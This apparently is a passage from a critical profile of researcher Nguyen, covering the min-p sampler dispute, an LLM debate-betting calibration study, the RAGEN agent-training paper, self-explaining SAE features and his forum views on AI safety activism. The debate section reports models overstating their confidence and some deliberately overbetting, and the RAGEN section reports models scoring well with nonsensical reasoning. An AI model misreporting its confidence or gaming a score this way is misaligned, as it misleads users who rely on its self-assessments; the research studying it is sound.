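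Nguyen and colleagues now acknowledge that the old search produced many false positives. Their appendix lists 12 projects that offer min-p, with 668,000 stars in total, and describes a narrower search that finds more than 13,000 code files. They also say that Hugging Face and another provider's staff could not give them usage data. Unsloth, which distributes compressed models, recommended min-p at 0.05 for its version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. This is more informative than any star count because it shows that some specialists found the method useful. However, nobody has published a reliable count of its users.

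Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, calls the original figures "fabricated". That word implies they were made up, but by Schaeffer's own account they came from a bad search. The evidence points to carelessness with a number that should have looked far too large to anyone who knew the field.

### Changes after peer review

Schaeffer and colleagues object to how the group made its corrections as well as to the original errors. The group restored the basic-sampling scores and replaced the adoption claim after acceptance, so no reviewer assessed the changes. It acknowledged some of the changes in a comment on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews. The critics call that comment "misleading and incomplete", but welcome the group's willingness to update its work.

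The group presents the revisions as part of a commitment to transparency. They corrected many details but left the headline claims almost as strong as before. In the November 2025 version, Nguyen and colleagues thank Schaeffer and Kazdan for "further constructive discussions which helped improve the quality of this paper", and they drop the pooled t-test and the claim about "all settings". But they still describe the first human study as a comparison of two samplers, although their table shows three. They still conclude that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity". In the introduction they call it superior at standard temperatures too, although elsewhere they say that min-p and top-p perform about equally at low temperatures.

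The critics took their findings to ICLR's programme chairs, who, Schaeffer says, told them to post a comment on OpenReview. Conferences rejected the critique more than once. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewers referred it for an ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct", and the ethics reviewer asked for less accusatory wording. Schaeffer thinks the system protects published errors. His complaint has some merit, because the critics had found real mistakes that the original reviewers missed. The critics' claims have also become stronger. In 2025 they wrote that the data weakly suggested a benefit at higher temperatures and that more research was needed to establish whether all samplers perform alike. In his 2026 post, Schaeffer wrote without qualification that min-p doesn't improve diversity.

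### Later comparisons

That claim about diversity matters because other researchers have built on min-p. Jiang and colleagues won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference, for a study of how similar language models' answers are. They tried min-p as a remedy, but 81% of response pairs still scored above 0.7 for similarity. They concluded that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer replies that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity before they tested it.

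Schaeffer is right that one sampler's failure doesn't rule out the others. But the critics' large sweep measured accuracy on maths problems, not diversity, so it can't show that min-p fails to increase diversity. A cutoff can only remove tokens, so min-p can't add variety at a given temperature. Any gain must come from making higher temperatures usable, so tests of diversity should compare samplers at each one's highest usable temperature.

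Most of the newer tests come from people proposing a replacement for min-p, who have an incentive to make it look weak. Nguyen and colleagues say that the developers of top-nσ reproduced min-p's advantage on GPQA and GSM8K at medium to high temperatures, which is more persuasive coming from competitors. Ding and colleagues, who developed min-k, group min-p with top-k and top-p as extremely sensitive to temperature, and report that all such methods collapse at extreme settings. The Llama results above fit both descriptions, since min-p holds up at higher temperatures than top-p but fails by τ = 3.

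*P-Less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sampler with no settings for the user to choose. ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2026, a year after the min-p paper's. Schaeffer objects that it used min-p as a main baseline and repeated the min-p paper's evaluation mistakes, by comparing p-less with other samplers at their default settings and averaging over a range of temperatures that favours p-less. When Tan, Wu and colleagues tried more settings, the gap nearly closed. On GSM8K with Llama 2 7B, top-p at 0.4 scored 0.264 on a measure that combines accuracy at temperatures from 0.5 to 2, and p-less scored 0.267.

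If a stricter top-p can almost match a sampler designed for high temperatures, part of min-p's lead over top-p at 0.9 probably comes from the choice of 0.9. Min-p mainly offers convenience. A user can leave it at 0.1, raise the temperature to 1.5 and still get sensible text, whereas top-p would need retuning. Hobbyists who write stories with these models change the temperature often, so this convenience may be most of what they wanted from min-p.

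## Research on overconfidence and agents, and views on AI risk

In the spring of 2025, after ICLR had accepted the min-p paper, Nguyen was studying whether a language model can detect when it is losing an argument. This is a question of calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models debate each other and bet on the result.

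The two are equal first authors, but Prasad did most of the hands-on work. Prasad, at the National University of Singapore, noticed the overconfidence while evaluating debates, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Nguyen proposed follow-up questions, revised the paper extensively and advised on experiments and publishing. They spent about $13 on access to the models.

### The debates

Ten models took part between February and May 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They debated six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing round. In each round, the two models wrote their speeches without seeing each other's, but they could read all speeches from earlier rounds. After every speech, the model bet between 0 and 100 on its chance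 of winning and explained the bet in a private note.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told so. In one of these three, each model was also told that its odds of winning were exactly 50%, and in another, the bets were public. The table shows average bets in percent.

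| Set-up | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Debates where both sides closed above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the odds are 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies, public bets | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Average confidence rose in every set-up, though not in every model. Against other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B rose from 78.8% to 92.8%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65.4% to 64.0%. Larger models and "reasoning" models were no better calibrated than the rest. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study of American college debaters, who put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, but whose estimates varied much more than the models' did.

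The opening average in the third set-up was exactly 50.0%, the correct figure, because models that bet too low, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%, offset models that bet too high, such as GPT-4o mini at 57%. The average later rose to 57.1%. About half of that rise came from the two lowest openers, Gemini and Qwen-Max, and Gemini's increase to 54% brought it closer to the right answer. o3-mini and QwQ-32B averaged about 50% at both the start and the end. Stating the odds therefore worked better than the overall rise suggests.

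### Why the result needs no judge

Prasad and Nguyen had no reliable way to decide who won each debate, so they relied on arithmetic. They had tried a jury of six AI judges, but it was unanimous in only 38% of the debates between different models and gave 72% of them to the side opposing the motion.

Exactly one side wins each debate, so N debates produce 2N bets and N wins. If the bets are well calibrated, debaters who bet 80 win 80% of the time, debaters who bet 60 win 60% of the time, and so on. The average bet must then equal the average success rate:

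average bet = N / 2N = 50%

In debates between different models, the closing bets averaged 83.3%, about 33 points above the 50% they should have averaged whoever won. This holds even if one side of a motion is easier to argue, because a model that expects the opposition to win 70% of the time should bet 70% when opposing and 30% when proposing, which still averages 50%.

Prasad and Nguyen overstate the case when they call it "a logical impossibility" for both sides of one debate to bet above 75. Both sides could have good reason for confidence, because each model had just written a speech its opponent hadn't read, much as each poker player sees cards the other doesn't. But if that explained the results, there should also be debates in which both sides had low confidence, and in all 60 debates between different models, both sides ended above 50%.

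### Belief or role-play

The arithmetic shows that the bets were too high, but the models may have been staying in role as debaters rather than betting what they believed. The prompts encouraged this by requiring each model to include a passage on "Why We Prevail" in its rebuttal, right before it placed its bet.

The betting rules are a further problem. According to an appendix, each debater had 100 tokens, the winner received both bets and the loser forfeited its own. Suppose a model has a chance p of winning, bets b and faces an opponent's bet of c. If the winner gets its own stake back plus the opponent's, the expected gain is

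p × c − (1 − p) × b

which is highest when b is zero. If the winner's own bet counts as profit too, the expected gain is

(2p − 1) × b + p × c

and the best bet is 100 whenever p is above 50%. Under neither reading does it pay to bet one's honest probability. Some models evidently thought along these lines. One, facing its own copy, decided to "bet the maximum amount to get the max dividend". Another called the debate "very close" and bet above 50 to show confidence.

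To check how often models deliberately overbet, Prasad and Nguyen had another model compare each bet with the private note beside it. Bets and notes matched in 94% of cases between different models, where overconfidence was highest, and in 84% to 86% of cases between copies. Deliberate overbetting therefore explains little of the main result. The check can't rule out role-play, though, because the model that placed each bet also wrote the note while playing the same part.

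The public bets could have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper's tables label this set-up as one without the 50% statement, while the printed prompt includes it. If the tables are right, making the bets public made almost no difference. If the prompt is right, models told that their odds were even opened at 50.0% in private and 63.5% in public, which would look very much like posturing.

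A smaller experiment with four rounds raises a similar doubt. Its five models had an average initial confidence of 49.7%, which Prasad and Nguyen attribute to the choice of models. But the same five started at about 73% in the main debates between different models, so something else must explain the lower figure, perhaps the wording of the prompt.

Other changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Prasad and Nguyen told models facing their own copies to consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose from 67.0% to 70.1%, about 3 points instead of 11. When they told models that the opponent was highly skilled, confidence rose by 6.7 points. Focusing on their own side's case probably causes part of the models' escalation, whether or not the bets express beliefs. A direct test would give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model with no side to defend. If the probabilities it gave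 the two sides added up to about 100%, the debaters' excess confidence would come from their role.

The study is therefore strong evidence about the confidence models report while arguing a case, but weaker evidence about what they believe. Reported confidence may matter more in practice. Prasad and Nguyen give the example of Devin, a coding agent that rates its own chance of completing a task. Its users need that rating to be right, regardless of what the agent believes. The study's percentages come from early 2025 models, which developers have since replaced with far more capable ones.

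### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

Nguyen had a smaller part in *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Northwestern University on which he is ninth of 18 authors. The project used reinforcement learning to train agents, which are models that act over several steps and respond to what happens. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

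The group scored whole attempts rather than single replies. They trained small models on a choice between two gambles, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake and a simulated online shop. On the simpler tasks, performance often improved and then collapsed. Wang and colleagues call this failure the "Echo Trap". Training rewards a line of reasoning that has worked, until the model repeats nearly the same phrases in every situation and stops exploring.

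Warning signs appeared before the collapse. In one run on the frozen-lake task, the spread of scores between attempts shrank sharply at step 40, while the average score held up until step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the training updates usually marked the point where the collapse became irreversible. To prevent this, the group trained only on the starting positions where the model's results varied most and made some changes to the update rule. With one training algorithm, dropping the least varied half of the data completely prevented the collapse on the frozen-lake task.

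They also found that models stopped reasoning when the score depended only on success. In Sokoban, the average length of the written reasoning fell from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps, and some models earned high scores with reasoning that made no sense. These were toy tasks, and most of the models had only half a billion parameters. The result is still relevant to the debate study, where Prasad and Nguyen also warn against treating a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer.

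### Making a model explain its own features

In August 2024, Nguyen had also tried to find out what a model was doing by looking inside it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", of which only a few are active at once and each ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, and in *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) had the model do it. They asked Google's small Gemma model for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced the internal representation of "X" with the feature, so that the model would define the feature as if it were a word.

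This often worked, but the model tended to describe a concept without naming the word that triggered it. A feature for words beginning with "char", for example, produced definitions that resembled "charity" or "charming". The explanations contradicted each other when the researchers inserted the feature too weakly, and became generic when they inserted it too strongly.

Nguyen posted two sets of improvements in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He noticed that the model was partly explaining the letter X, so he replaced the letter with a special token for unreadable text and removed almost all of the question. Then, in a log headed 28 August, he averaged the features for "France" and "capital cities" and got descriptions of Paris, though sometimes of other towns.

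His most successful method added five to ten passages in which the feature was highly active, with the triggering word blanked out. He reported that the model then named "compile", a difficult case, every time across a wide range of strengths. He claimed the same for "char", but the outputs he posted are less convincing, and one explains "Char" as a reference to the Catholic Church.

Nguyen also doesn't address whether the passages alone might have produced "compile", since a model can often guess a blanked-out word from the surrounding text. Testing this would require a run with the passages but without the feature, and his log doesn't include one. He reported failures, including a feature for pairs of names that his shorter prompt handled better, and called the work a "quick and dirty test run".

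Later researchers got better results by training models to explain their own features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a small amount of this training clearly outperformed untrained methods, including the one Nguyen had been adjusting. Models also explained their own features better than other, even more capable models did, which supports the original idea of asking the model itself.

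### Protest for AI safety

Nguyen has stated his views on AI risk mostly in short forum comments, several of them undated. He has argued most strongly that AI safety needs a protest movement like Fridays for Future.

He set out the case after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and probably before October 2023, in a reply to ExponentialDragon's *How to make climate activists care for other existential risks*. ExponentialDragon wanted to persuade climate activists to take up dangers from technology. Nguyen said he had "basically the exact same plan", except that he would start with people already angry about image generators and chatbots. He described activism as escalating from friendly education and meetings with officials to demonstrations, and thought most people who begin with the friendly stage are too reluctant to move beyond it.

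ExponentialDragon had cited the philosopher Toby Ord's warning in *The Precipice* that urging people to swap a cause they love for another backfires, and added that activists might lose their community, since the movement against AI risk had little to offer in its place. Nguyen answered that climate campaigners routinely take on neighbouring causes, such as animal rights and decolonisation, and that he had changed focus himself. He had also asked people working on AI governance at effective altruism conferences about the risk to the field's reputation. He wrote that they were open to the idea but would be careful about supporting it outright.

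This answers only part of Ord's objection. Ord warned about replacing one cause with another, whereas campaigners who add a cause keep their friends and their politics. The causes Nguyen lists also share a political outlook with much of the climate movement, and fear of advanced AI may not fit that outlook as easily. His own conversion is only one case, though he had more experience of protest than most people in the discussion, as police had investigated him over his climate placard.

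Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who made a similar argument in 2023. He said AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Nguyen's version of the argument starts more gently than Hoel's.

In another comment from about the same time, Nguyen rejects the complaint that a cause is too obscure or unpopular to campaign for. He argues that nobody would need activists if everybody already agreed. That is a good answer to people who dismiss activism in general, but it doesn't help anyone choose a cause, because bad ideas are unpopular too.

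### Talking about AI and predicting it

Nguyen's advice on explaining AI risk to the public is more cautious. In a comment that also seems to date from 2023 or slightly earlier, he recommends using simple language and leaving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until later. When he opened with it, listeners became defensive and argued about whether AI would be smarter than them. He instead starts with the power people are giving to AI and the billions companies are spending to make it more capable. He ends by saying that nobody knows how to make sure such systems respect human values.

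Nguyen concedes that this understates the danger. A listener may agree to something much milder than what Nguyen believes, and feel misled on hearing the rest. He bases the advice on his own conversations, and he doesn't say how many of those listeners later accepted the stronger claim.

In a comment on the forum post *who will you be after chatgpt takes your job*, Nguyen wrote that people who work more closely with AI are more likely to overestimate it, and that his peers in AI safety expected progress too soon. He still preferred that error to the opposite one "when playing Russian Roulette with humanity's future".

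That view is consistent, because someone can think that advanced AI is probably decades away and still prepare for it to come early, if being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too soon. But AI has advanced so quickly since then that his peers' expectations about timing look more reasonable than he allowed.

In a LessWrong comment posted between the Nonlinear dispute and his August 2024 experiments, Nguyen wrote that he had never addressed an AI as an assistant. He said he treated it as an "inner monologue" and corrected its mistakes as he would correct his own thoughts. He suggested that researchers test prompts written this way, and guessed that they might make models more precise about which requests to refuse.

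Marc Carauleanu, who was working on the approach under discussion, agreed that models were then more like an extension of the mind than independent agents, but expected this to change soon and thought most of the biggest long-term risks would come from agents. The spread of agents since then supports Carauleanu's choice of focus, and Nguyen later worked on them in RAGEN.

In his LessWrong comments, Nguyen never discusses whether developers should release model weights. His work on a sampler popular with users of open-weight models isn't evidence of a position either.

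### The Nonlinear comment

In 2023 Nguyen also commented on the dispute over Nonlinear, where he had been an intern. He argued that the organisation had been given little or no chance to answer the published allegations, and that written records could have settled many of them. He supported people's right to make such allegations publicly. He also acknowledged that he had a stake, because he relied on Nonlinear for references and had interned at no other effective altruist organisation.
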